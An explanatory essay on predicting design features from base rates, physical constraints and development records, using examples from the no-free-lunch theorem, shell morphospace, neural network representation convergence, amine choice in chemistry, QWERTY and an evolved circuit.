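David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods that examine the same number of designs do equally well on average across every possible way of assigning quality to the designs. Suppose there are four designs, each either good or bad, and a searcher can examine two. There are 16 ways to assign good and bad to the designs. Whichever two the searcher examines, at least one is good in 12 of the 16 cases. Letting the first result decide where to look next doesn't help, because each remaining design is good in exactly half of the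 cases that fit the first result.

The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this to any finite set of designs and scores. All search methods that never examine the same design twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to designs. So a method that always moves to the worst neighbour does as well, on average, as one that always moves to the best.

Dembski used the theorem against evolution in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. He argued that if evolution does no better than blind search on average, it can succeed only on a suitable set of scores, and that the choice of this set is evidence of design.

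But the average gives equal weight to every possible problem, which is only one possible measure. If each of a million designs is either good or bad, there are 2^1,000,000 possible problems. Fewer than one in 2^99 of them can be described in at least 100 fewer bits than it takes to list every result. So in nearly all of them, knowing that a design is good doesn't usefully help predict whether its neighbours are. Gyges replies that the problems people want to solve are not drawn at random from this set, and that many of them resemble one another.

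The same reply applies to proteins, because changing one amino acid usually leaves most of the others interacting as before. According to Miller's fit to laboratory data, about 6 in 1,000 copies of beta-lactamase still gave some protection against ampicillin after 14 random changes. That share is far higher than we would expect among random chains. Dembski was right that a search needs a suitable problem, and we can ask why chemistry supplies so many suitable ones. An answer would explain why evolution works without giving any reason to doubt that it does.

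### Rarity as evidence of selection

A low base rate can still be evidence about the process that produced an existing design. The genetic code is the table that cells use to translate three-letter groups of RNA, called codons, into amino acids. There are 64 codons for 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so most amino acids have several. When a cell misreads a letter, it often inserts the same amino acid or one with similar chemistry.

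In 1998, Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst estimated how many random genetic codes would limit the damage from errors as well as the real one does. They kept the blocks of codons that share an amino acid and shuffled the amino acids among them. *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code* gives their estimate as about one in a million. *On the efficiency of the genetic code after frameshift mutations* reports a later test in which the real code outperformed more than 99.99% of a million random codes.

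Suppose selection for tolerance of errors would produce a code this good one time in ten, while random assignment would do so one time in a million. By Bayes' rule, the code's quality multiplies the odds of selection over random assignment by 100,000. The base rate of one in a million is the probability of a code this good if there was no selection, not a forecast of what the process will produce.

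The result still depends on which codes we count and which other explanations we consider. *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code* objects that keeping the blocks doesn't fit the non-standard codes found in some organisms. *Simulated evolution applied to study the genetic code optimality* describes a theory that the code follows the pathways by which cells came to make new amino acids from older ones, which would make error tolerance a by-product. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore strong evidence against a random shuffle, but weaker evidence of selection for error tolerance.

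If Axe's estimate is anywhere near right, beta-lactamase almost certainly did not arise as a single random chain, and biologists don't think it did. Gradual selection would also make a working enzyme far more likely than a random draw would, so advocates of intelligent design can't infer a designer from the estimate alone.

### Where small steps fail

A search that accepts only improvements can stop at a *local peak*, a design that every small change makes worse even though better designs exist elsewhere. *Evolution of the genetic code* describes the code as partly optimised on a rugged landscape, one with many such peaks. Which changes count as small depends on the process that makes them. On paper, a series of simple swaps between amino acids would improve the code, but in a living cell, a single swap would alter almost every protein at once and probably kill the cell.

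Interactions between changes can also block paths. Two mutations that are harmless separately may destabilise a protein together. Miller finds that the share of working beta-lactamases falls faster and faster as random mutations accumulate, as we would expect if harmful combinations were common.

The hardest case for search is an isolated peak, a good design surrounded by useless ones. Combination locks are deliberately designed this way. A six-digit lock has a million possible combinations, and a good one gives no sign when the first three digits are right. If a worn lock clicks at each correct digit, a thief needs at most 60 tries. The correct combination is still one in a million, but the clicks let the thief find it one digit at a time.

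Selection also can only improve something that already works a little. The first working molecules had no such predecessors, so the chance of getting one depended roughly on the base rate among random chains. A rate of one in 10^77 would make them hopelessly unlikely, but they may have had much simpler functions than an enzyme like beta-lactamase. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* estimates that some RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions make up about one in 10^12 or 10^13 random sequences. A typical laboratory pool contains about 10^15 sequences, so it should have at least a hundred of these molecules before any selection begins.

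## How constraints remove most of the possibilities

If an airliner has 100 windows and each can be open or closed, there are 2^100 possible settings, but the cabin holds its pressure at cruising altitude only when every window is closed. The count of 2^100 assumes that each window can be set independently of the others. The pressure requirement removes that independence, because one open window lets the air out even if the other 99 are closed.

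### The base rate among workable designs

Let C be the set of designs that can exist and do the job. If we know that the product will work, the base rate of a feature F that matters is

m(F and C) / m(C),

which is the weight of the workable designs with F, divided by the weight of all workable designs. For an open window, this is 0, compared with 1 − 1/2^100 among all settings.

The constraint also settles the earlier disagreement about how to list the possibilities. The probability of a sealed cabin ranged from 1 in 10^30 to 1 in 2, depending on the list. The constraint leaves only one item on each list, so the probability is now 1 whichever list is used.

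The choice of measure matters again if several designs remain. Suppose 90 of the windows are in the pressurised cabin and 10 are in an unpressurised tail. The constraint closes the 90 and leaves 2^10, or 1,024, possible settings of the other 10. The probability that at least one window is open is then 1,023/1,024 if we weight each setting equally, and 10/11 if we weight each possible number of open windows, from 0 to 10, equally.

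We also have to describe the job correctly. Skydivers can fly at 13,000 feet with the aircraft door open because the cabin is unpressurised. We can use a constraint to predict what a working product will be like, but not whether anybody will manage to build one.

### Waste heat

Constraints can also force designers to accept a feature they would rather avoid. A heat engine, such as a steam turbine, takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. Suppose the hot side is at 600 K (kelvin, degrees above absolute zero) and the cold side is at 300 K, about room temperature.

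When heat flows into or out of something at a steady temperature, its entropy changes by the heat divided by the temperature. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy never falls. If an engine takes 1,000 joules from a hot side at 600 kelvin, the entropy there falls by 1,000/600, or about 1.67 joules per kelvin. The cold side, at 300 kelvin, must gain at least that much entropy, which takes 1,000/600 × 300 = 500 joules of rejected heat. So the engine wastes at least half the heat it takes in, and real engines waste more.

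Engineers have spent two centuries trying to reduce waste heat, but selection can't eliminate a feature that every candidate has. We can predict waste heat without counting the possible designs or putting a measure on them.

This certainty applies only to engines that work between those two temperatures. With a hot side at 1,200 K, the minimum waste falls to a quarter. A fuel cell turns chemical energy directly into electricity, so the limit on heat engines doesn't apply to it. The limit therefore doesn't justify predicting that every future power source will waste half its heat.

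### Raup's map of shells

We can rarely derive the workable designs from a law of physics, and usually have to infer them from the designs that exist. The palaeontologist David Raup showed how to do this for coiled shells in *Geometric analysis of shell coiling; general problems* (1966). A coiled shell is roughly a tube that winds around an axis and widens as it grows. According to Solé, in *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual*, Raup could generate all the theoretical forms from three numbers:

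- W is the factor by which the spiral grows in one full turn.
- D is the distance from the axis to the tube's inner edge, divided by the distance to its outer edge.
- T measures how far the tube slides along the axis as it turns. It is zero for a flat coil and large for a tall, pointed snail.

A fourth number can describe the shape of the opening. *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* notes that Raup assumed the parameters were independent and every combination was possible. He drew the results with an analogue computer and an oscilloscope.

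Real shells occupy a fairly small part of this space. Snails, bivalves (such as clams), brachiopods (which also have two-part shells) and cephalopods (the group that includes squid and nautiluses) are mostly in separate regions of it. The share they occupy depends on where we stop the axes, since W has no upper limit, but the clustering doesn't depend on that choice.

One of the boundaries lies where successive turns of the shell stop overlapping. Suppose the outer edge of the tube is 10 cm from the axis and W is 2, so the outer edge was at 5 cm one turn earlier. If D is 0.3, the inner edge is now at 3 cm, and the new turn overlaps the old one. If D is 0.6, the inner edge is at 6 cm, which leaves a 1 cm gap between the turns. In general, the turns separate when W is greater than 1/D. Bivalves must have separate turns, because overlapping turns would prevent the hinge from working. Most ammonoids,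 extinct relatives of the squid that lived in flat coiled shells, have overlapping turns.

### Why parts of the map are empty

A region may be empty because its shells are impossible, because they work badly, or because evolution never reached them. Each explanation calls for a different test and has different implications for someone who wants to build such a shell.

| Explanation | How to test it | Does it bind an engineer? |
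|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | Derive it from geometry or physics, and look for a counterexample | Yes |
| Works badly | Build the shape and measure how well it performs | Only if the engineer's design has the same job |
| Never reached | See whether the region fills up given more time or a different starting point | No |

Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015), in *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, point out that some shells have separated turns, including those of the ammonoids' probable ancestors and of some later ammonoids. The curve W = 1/D, beyond which the turns separate, is therefore unlikely to be an absolute limit for these animals. Shells beyond it are weaker and move less easily through water, which suggests that poor function kept most ammonoids from evolving such shells.

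Tendler and colleagues also tested whether evolution had not had time to fill the map. Ammonoids lived for more than 300 million years and went through several mass extinctions, each of which wiped out most of them. The researchers plotted 891 genera by W and D in three periods between or after extinctions, and each set filled a similar triangle. Any two of the triangles shared between 71% and 84% of the area they covered together. If the rest of the map had been empty only for lack of time, we would expect the survivors to have spread into new parts of it at least once.

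They explained the triangle by trade-offs. The shape at each corner is the best for one task, and a species sits closer to the corner whose task matters more to it. If they are right, a shell outside the triangle does worse at every task than some shell inside it. Model shells have the least drag near one corner and enclose the most volume for a given amount of shell near another. The third task, fast growth, is more speculative, because the fossils contain no data on growth and the authors chose the tasks after they knew where the corners were. Development, the process by which an egg grows into an adult, could also explain the refilling, since all the survivors had inherited similar ways of growing a shell.

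It can be hard to check whether poor function explains why a shape is missing, because the answer depends on what we assume about how the animal builds. Earlier researchers assumed that a shell thickens in proportion to its size. On that assumption, the coil that encloses the most space for a given amount of material is impossibly tight and matches no real species. Okabe and Yoshimura (2017), in *Optimal designs of mollusk shells from bivalves to snails*, let thickness grow more slowly than size. The best shapes then resembled bivalves, flat coils or tall snails, depending on how much more slowly the thickness grew. They warn that saving material is only one of the pressures on a shell.

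Biologists disagree about how often development is responsible for the gaps. Vertebrate limbs have changed in many ways over 300 million years, but no species has two short upper-arm bones joined end to end. Such an arm might be useless, or embryos might never develop one for selection to act on, much as mutation seldom produces certain RNA shapes. Galis (2018) argues in *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals* that developmental constraints keep evolution from reaching some forms that would be advantageous. Vermeij (2015) examined 32 states that seem forbidden to various groups of organisms in *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution* and argued that no such constraint is absolute.

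Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, objects that infinitely many forms are missing, so it makes sense to ask why one is missing only if we had some reason to expect it. He thinks Raup had such a reason, because Raup's model is based on how shells grow. That defence depends on the model being accurate, but Collins, Klapaukh and colleagues (2021), in *Going round the twist*, found that its assumptions failed for all 25 gastropod species (snails and their relatives) they examined. Some points on the map may therefore describe shells that no snail could grow.

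A shell that evolution can't reach may still be easy for an engineer to make. Researchers made the model shells for the drag tests out of Plexiglas, so the shells didn't have to grow from an embryo. In *Limits in the evolution of biological form*, McGhee (2015) suggests looking on Saturn's moon Titan and Neptune's moon Triton for life forms that would function but that development on Earth could never produce. Before drawing conclusions about technology from an empty region, we need to know which constraints emptied it.

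### Convergence and contingency

When few designs work, independent builders should often arrive at the same one. If two builders are each equally likely to end up with any of K workable designs, they will match with probability 1/K. More generally, in the notation used earlier, the probability of a match is the sum of q(d)² over all designs d. So we can measure convergence, the independent arrival at similar designs, without first listing the possibilities.

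But q(d) describes the whole process, so a high rate of matches may have causes other than constraints. Two teams that learned from the same textbook may choose the same design from a hundred good ones. Matches are better evidence of constraints when the builders have different starting points and methods.

Evolutionary biologists have disagreed for decades about how much convergence to expect. Stephen Jay Gould argued for contingency, the dependence of an outcome on a history that could have gone otherwise. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, he described the animals of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed about 500 million years old. He thought their body plans were extraordinarily varied and that nobody could have predicted at the time which lines would survive. If we could replay the tape of life a million times, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again."

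Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had studied the same fossils, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected cases of convergence, such as the camera-like eyes that vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately. He argued that if evolution repeatedly produces the same few solutions, something like humans was bound to evolve. McGhee (2010), in *Predictability and the Evolutionary Process*, calls the two views opposite extremes and attributes much convergence to the fact that life can't occupy most of the map of possible forms.

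Biologists have since performed Gould's replay on a small scale, though he thought nobody could. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews experiments in which identical populations evolve separately under identical conditions. The populations often improve by similar amounts, but they differ more in their traits and more still in their mutations. In one experiment, only one of 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after more than 65,000 generations of the experiment. Replays showed that this ability depended on earlier mutations.

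Comparisons between wild species are also mixed. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out to eat, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. According to Blount and colleagues, close relatives tend to evolve similar solutions, and distant ones are more likely to differ. Convergence between close relatives is weaker evidence of constraint, because they also share genes and ways of developing.

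The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gould's doubt was about a very specific outcome, the evolution of one species, while Conway Morris's examples are of broad features such as eyes. Constraints could make eyes almost certain and still leave the existence of humans to chance. Eyes evolved many times, but as far as we know a species that builds telescopes has evolved only once, so we can infer little from the convergence of eyes about how often intelligence like ours would appear.

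### Constraints on minds

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro applied a similar argument to minds. Many philosophers accept *multiple realisability*, the thesis that physically different systems can have the same mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might correspond to one physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot. If so, pain can't be identical to any one kind of brain state.

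In *The Mind Incarnate*, Shapiro (2004) defended a rival view, the mental constraint thesis. *Corkscrews and kites; vats and bodies* (2007), a blog post on the book, quotes the thesis as the claim that "few distinct kinds of brains" can "actually produce human-like psychological capacities". Part of Shapiro's evidence is that the areas of mammals' brains that handle touch and sight are laid out as maps. For example, neighbouring patches of skin send signals to neighbouring patches of brain, which keeps connections short between cells that work together.

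This is good evidence of a constraint on brains made of nerve cells, although mammals may also have inherited the arrangement from a common ancestor. It's less clear that the constraint applies to minds in general. Two units of a simulated network can exchange numbers wherever the computer stores those units, so software doesn't need to lay out its maps the same way.

Shapiro also questioned how philosophers count realisations. In *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017), he and Thomas Polger argue that two watches don't count as different realisations just because one has a slightly longer minute hand. Anyone who says that minds have many realisations needs to explain which differences matter. This is again the problem of choosing a description, because the number of different realisations can range from one for all watches to one for each watch, depending on how detailed the description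 is.

Defenders of multiple realisability have replied that the two theses don't conflict. *Multiple Realizability, Constraints, and Identity* (2013) argues that the mental constraint thesis has no bearing on whether psychology reduces to a science of the brain, because it doesn't contradict the version of multiple realisability relevant to that question. Even a few realisations are more than one, so pain could be multiply realised even if only three kinds of system could feel it.

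This seems right as a defence of multiple realisability, but it doesn't refute the part of Shapiro's thesis that matters for prediction. If only three kinds of system could have human-like abilities, we could predict a lot about any future system that had them. Yudkowsky's remark that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia would then be false of the systems most people want to know about, even though it was true of possible designs in general.

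### Do neural networks come to represent things alike?

Separately trained neural networks allow a direct test of convergence in an engineered system. A network turns each input, such as a picture, into a list of numbers called a representation. Two networks may use completely different numbers for the same picture, so researchers compare the relations between pictures. One common measure counts how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other. With 1,000 pictures, two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 of these neighbours per picture on average, so an average of three would be far above chance.

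Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses several possible reasons. One is that fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle one, which is the kind of constraint Shapiro had in mind. Another is that the usual training method tends to find simple solutions, in which case the generator would explain the convergence.

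Some of the agreement was an artefact of how researchers measured it. If a network uses at least 1,000 numbers for each of 1,000 pictures, a linear formula can usually convert them exactly into another network's numbers, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Larger networks can therefore look more alike on some measures just because they are larger. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the challenge from Gröger and colleagues in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is that part of the apparent alignment may come from a growing number of chance correlations. Their re-examination of the evidence still found agreement about nearest neighbours.

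*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) reports the same division. Networks match in which items they place close together but not in how far apart they place them, even when the measure of distance is adapted to how the data spread around each point. So two capable networks may both place foxes next to wolves but at different distances.

Brains offer a comparison with a very different way of learning. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether factors that are supposed to make networks converge, such as larger size and training on more tasks, also make them more like human brains. Any resemblance could arise partly because language models learn from text that people wrote. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) instead compares people with one another and reports that simple rotations connect their brain activity in a shared space,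 even when they have looked at different images. Human brains share much of their biology, so this is weaker evidence about what any mind must be like.

Even the agreement that remains is open to interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to, and that measured similarity depends on the inputs. If the pictures are all of cats and lorries, any competent network will sort them into the same two groups. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of data but says there is no good reason to describe this as convergence on an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. As with the frog, networks that group flies with black dots might be tracking either one.

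Most of the networks in these comparisons also learned by similar methods, often from overlapping data, which could explain why they agree. A better test would vary the training method while keeping the tasks the same. The agreement should persist if the tasks impose the constraint, and weaken if the training method favours certain solutions. Either way, the comparisons only show that networks sort their inputs alike, and two systems that sort pictures alike can still do very different things with them.

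## What a known development history adds

If separately trained networks agree because people train them in similar ways, a forecaster can predict that the next network trained that way will agree with them, without knowing which constraint or habit causes the agreement. Similarly, airliners almost never take off with a cabin window open, and that record is a much better guide to the next takeoff than the number of ways 100 windows could be open or closed.

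The *realised base rate* of a feature is its share among the designs that similar processes have already built. It can differ greatly from the base rate over designs, which is the feature's share among all possible designs.

### Why the record usually predicts better

Every past product of a process is a draw from q, the probabilities that the process ends in each design. As the record grows, the share of products with a feature therefore approaches the feature's probability under q. This share already reflects the effects of the generator, selection and constraints. If 8 of a factory's last 400 aircraft had a leaking door seal, we can estimate a 2% chance that the next one will, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, without listing the ways a seal can leak.

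Records are less useful for rare features. If none of 300 aircraft had a certain fault, its rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 aircraft without the fault only about one time in 20. But the record barely helps distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in a billion, because it would be likely under either.

### Which record to use

Suppose a new company is about to deliver its first airliner, a jet with a carbon-fibre body, and an insurer wants to know how likely regulators are to ground the model in its first year. Suppose also that regulators have grounded 2% of all new models, 5% of those with carbon-fibre bodies and 20% of first models from new companies. The jet belongs to all three classes. This is an example of the *reference class problem*, which arises because one thing belongs to many classes and the rate of a given feature differs between them.

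Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a difficulty for people who define probabilities as frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, except those too uninformative to guide decisions. The affected interpretations include the classical one, which gives each possible case equal probability. The different lists of window settings are an example of this version, so a forecaster can't avoid the problem by ignoring the record and counting possible designs.

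Hájek separated the question of what the probability of a grounding is from the question of which probability the insurer should use to set a premium. He answered the first by saying that probability always depends on a condition, so there is one probability given that the jet is a new model and another given that it comes from a new company, and neither is *the* probability. He conceded that this answer leaves the second question open.

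The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics, but narrow classes have few members. Perhaps only two new companies have ever started with a carbon-fibre jet, and regulators grounded neither jet. If the true grounding rate were 20%, there would still be a 64% chance of seeing no groundings in two cases, so the insurer can learn very little from this record.

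*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with thousands of policies is therefore better placed than someone forecasting one unprecedented machine.

Knowing why a class has its rate also helps. If regulators ground new companies' aircraft mostly because inexperienced staff make mistakes, and this company hired its staff from an established maker, the 20% figure becomes less relevant. The best class contains products that were developed similarly in the ways that affect the feature.

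### Chemists' favourite ingredients

Human habit can make the record of what people have made differ greatly from what a count of the options would predict, even when the popular options work no better than the others. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, examined metal oxides that form crystals with amines, organic relatives of ammonia. Chemists make these materials by heating the ingredients in water and count a reaction as a success if it yields a crystal good enough to determine its structure with X-rays.

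A public database held 5,010 such structures, which contained 415 different amines. Seventy of the amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures. On average, each of these 70 appeared in about 56 structures, and each of the others in about three.

Jia and colleagues tested whether the popular amines were cheaper, easier to buy or more likely to form crystals. They chose 55 amines that major suppliers sell, of which 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 were not in the database. Prices did not differ significantly between the groups. They planned ten reactions for each amine, choosing the acidity and the quantity of amine at random, and reported 548 experiments. They got at least one good crystal from 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

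The experiments tested only 55 amines, so they could have missed a modest advantage for the popular ones. They also covered a single family of materials, the vanadium borates, while the database covers many. But a modest advantage would not explain why the average popular amine has about 18 times as many published structures as the average unpopular one.

Jia and colleagues think that chemists tend to choose ingredients they know have worked, whether from their own experience, a supervisor's or the literature. Each publication that uses an amine then makes that amine more likely to appear in the next one. The researchers did not identify the exact psychological cause, but they found a similar habit in old laboratory notebooks. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions, almost all at pH 8, the published precedent. The random experiments succeeded over a wide range of pH.

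Suppose we want to predict whether the next published structure will contain one of the 70 popular amines. Counting amines gives a probability of 17%, and the experiments on how well they work give little reason to change it. The publication record gives 79%, which is the better forecast as long as chemists keep choosing amines the way they have so far.

The same record is a poor guide to which untried reactions would work. Jia and colleagues trained one set of computer models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 chosen at random, then tested both on 110 new reactions. The best model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time, and the best one trained on random choices was right 79% of the time. For 23 reactions, the model trained on human choices predicted failure and the other predicted success, and 16 of those reactions succeeded. The two models made the same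 prediction for all the others.

A popular choice can also be a good one. Jia and colleagues mention polyethylene glycol, an additive that helps proteins form crystals. It appears in 36% of the entries in a database of protein structures, but its success rate is 59%, so researchers may be using it too little. We could not tell from popularity alone that this case differs from the amines.

### The QWERTY dispute

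Separating habit from merit is harder when nobody can repeat the original choice under different conditions. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to assign 26 letters to 26 keys, yet most English-language keyboards have the same arrangement. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that events early in the typewriter's history had fixed this arrangement.

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, began with an alphabetical keyboard. The typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys. Remington took over production in 1873 and made the last changes to what became the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and inventors had already designed typewriters without typebars. One rival layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a row of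 ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

But touch typing developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. According to David, typists had a reason to learn QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices had a reason to buy those machines because typists knew the layout. A manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, but a trained typist could not easily switch to another layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

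David compared this process to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. We draw a ball, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. After 100 draws, every number of red draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so nobody can predict at the start which colour will be ahead. But if 90 of the 100 draws were red, the next is red with probability 91/102, or about 89%. Someone who knew only that there were two colours would estimate 50%. In the version David applied to keyboards, the advantage of being ahead keeps growing, and almost all the balls are eventually one colour.

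David also called QWERTY the "wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments in which typists switched to August Dvorak's layout and gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. In 1990 two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, questioned this evidence. Galbraith and Kay (2025) write in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that Dvorak conducted the Navy study himself and stood to profit from his patent. They add that a government study of 20 typists, published in 1956, found no justification for switching.

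Liebowitz and Margolis cited three other studies, in which Dvorak's layout was 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster, and concluded that it had no clear advantage. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replied that a layout with a lead of that size would normally win in a competitive market unless something blocked it.

The time needed to retrain could have kept typists from switching to Dvorak's layout. If a typist lost 100 hours of work to become 5% faster, recovering the loss would take about 2,100 hours of typing. Many typists would be sensible to stay with QWERTY, even if they would have chosen Dvorak's layout as beginners. History would then explain why people still use QWERTY, though nobody today would be making a mistake by using it. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, likewise describes only some of the processes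 that depend on early events as ones that economists have linked to poor outcomes.

*Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the history blog Jane Takes On History, sides with Liebowitz and Margolis. It cites laboratory markets in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether people would stay with an inferior product and found no case where they did. This is some evidence that such cases are uncommon, but a laboratory can't easily recreate a workforce with years of training on one keyboard.

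QWERTY also suited the machine Sholes designed it for, in which 44 typebars hung in a circle and neighbouring ones were the most likely to jam. Kay searched Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, for successive letters whose typebars were neighbours. He found 146 cases with QWERTY and 5,599 with an alphabetical keyboard. Galbraith and Kay give 2,358 for Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was therefore excellent at reducing jams, but computer keyboards have no typebars to jam.

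In 2011 Kay took these results as support for David's view that passing circumstances had shaped the keyboard. By 2025 he and Galbraith had rejected that view, arguing that QWERTY lets typists alternate hands efficiently, and that computer users can now rearrange their keys but seldom change the basic layout. The second argument is weak because David's explanation relied on the difficulty of retraining, and typists who rearrange their keys in software still have to retrain.

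Galbraith and Kay also accept that Sholes could have swapped some letters, such as V and J, without causing many more jams. They tried ten such swaps, and none did better than QWERTY at alternating hands, though their test used only ten common letter pairs and five common triplets. So most layouts seem to have been ruled out on merit, but several good ones remained, and Sholes's choice among those may have been partly chance. The foreign versions also fit this explanation. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) describes layouts such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ as efficient adaptations to local needs. They also keep most of QWERTY's order, which would be unlikely if their designers had started from scratch.

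A count has also figured in the debate about what Sholes and Remington intended. All the letters of "typewriter" are in the top row of letters, and David wrote that this let salesmen impress customers by typing the name quickly. Kay calculated that a random arrangement would put them all there about one time in 5,000 and concluded that the designers had probably done it on purpose. But Sholes did not arrange the letters at random, and some other relevant word in the top row would have seemed just as striking. Galbraith and Kay later called the story unlikely.

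A forecaster in 1910 could have predicted the next year's keyboards from recent sales without deciding why QWERTY was common. The reason matters more when forecasting keyboards without typebars, such as those on computers. If preventing jams had been QWERTY's only advantage, we would expect it to have become less common on computers. It did not, so either its users' training or some other merit must have kept it in use.

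### The same task with a different designer

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, reported that a computer program had designed a circuit without an engineer's habits. The circuit had to output a high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and a low voltage for the other. Thompson used a chip whose logic and connections a computer can reset, and gave the program a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Each design took 1,800 bits to specify, so there were about 10^542 possible designs.

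An engineer normally includes a clock, a regular pulse that makes each part of the circuit wait until its inputs have settled. The engineer can then treat every signal as a 0 or a 1 and ignore the electrical behaviour in between. Thompson provided no clock and did not require the program to follow this simplification. The program started with 50 random designs, loaded each onto the real chip, scored how well it separated the tones, and bred new designs from the better ones, with random changes. Within about 5,000 generations, it had produced a circuit that worked almost perfectly.

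The circuit relied on physical effects that human designers avoid. Some cells had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. They may have affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also worked less well outside a limited temperature range and when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

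A forecaster who had studied every tone detector that engineers had built on chips of this type would have thought it almost certain that the new design would work equally well anywhere on the chip. But the new design came from a different process, even though the specification was the same.

This experiment did not test whether circuits were portable. Every candidate ran in the same corner of the same chip, so a design that would fail elsewhere scored no lower. Engineers' circuits are portable largely because engineers habitually design them that way, and Thompson's method did not rely on that habit. In later experiments, he scored candidates on several chips at different temperatures and obtained more robust circuits.

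Counting designs would not have helped the forecaster much either. Nearly all the 10^542 designs fail at the task, and nobody knows what share of the successful ones depend on the quirks of a particular piece of silicon. We can't estimate that share from one circuit, but it does show that a record of human-made designs may not apply when something other than a human does the designing.

### When history is a weak guide

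The process can also change while people remain in charge of it. If a factory finds that 2% of its door seals leak, it will probably improve them, and the old rate will then be too high for new seals. A new supplier or a rushed schedule could make it too low. Records that go further back provide more data, but the older data may describe a process that no longer exists.

New conditions can make a record misleading even when the product stays the same. A seal that has never leaked on short flights in Europe may leak in an Arctic winter, because cold stiffens rubber. A record can also mislead when the tested specimens differ from the product in an important way, as they did in the Comet's fatigue tests.

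The choice of reference class matters most for the first system of its kind, which has no track record and has to be judged by the records of similar systems. The first jet airliner could be compared with other aircraft, other pressure vessels or other de Havilland products, and each group has a different record. AI systems trained on human writing pose the same difficulty, since people compare them both with humans and with earlier software.

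Few products are new in every respect, though. An aircraft with a new kind of engine may have ordinary doors, and the record for such doors still applies if the engine doesn't affect them. We should therefore ask, for each feature, whether the development process has changed in ways that matter to it, rather than treat the whole product as familiar or new.

### Mixing the two rates

We often don't know whether the process is the same. Let r be the probability that it is, h the realised base rate from the record, and b the rate we would expect from a different process. Then

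P(F) = r × h + (1 − r) × b.

The base rate over designs can serve as b only if the other process would choose designs roughly in proportion to the measure. The amines provide a case where it could. Suppose a laboratory has made a new crystal, and we think there is a 70% chance that a chemist chose the amine in the usual way and a 30% chance that a machine drew it at random from the list of 415. For a popular amine, h is 79% and b is 17%, if we assume that popular and unpopular amines succeed equally often. The probability that the crystal contains one is

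0.7 × 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.17 = 0.60.

The result is also evidence about the process. If the amine is popular, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that a chemist is choosing from 70% to about 92%, and our forecast for the laboratory's next crystal rises to 74%. If the amine is unpopular, the probability falls to about 37% and the forecast to 40%. A few more crystals would largely settle which rate to use.

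A small doubt about the process can matter much more when the feature is rare in the record. Suppose a fault has occurred in 1 in 10,000 products, we are 99% sure that the process is unchanged, and we would expect the fault half the time if it has changed. The probability of the fault is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0051,

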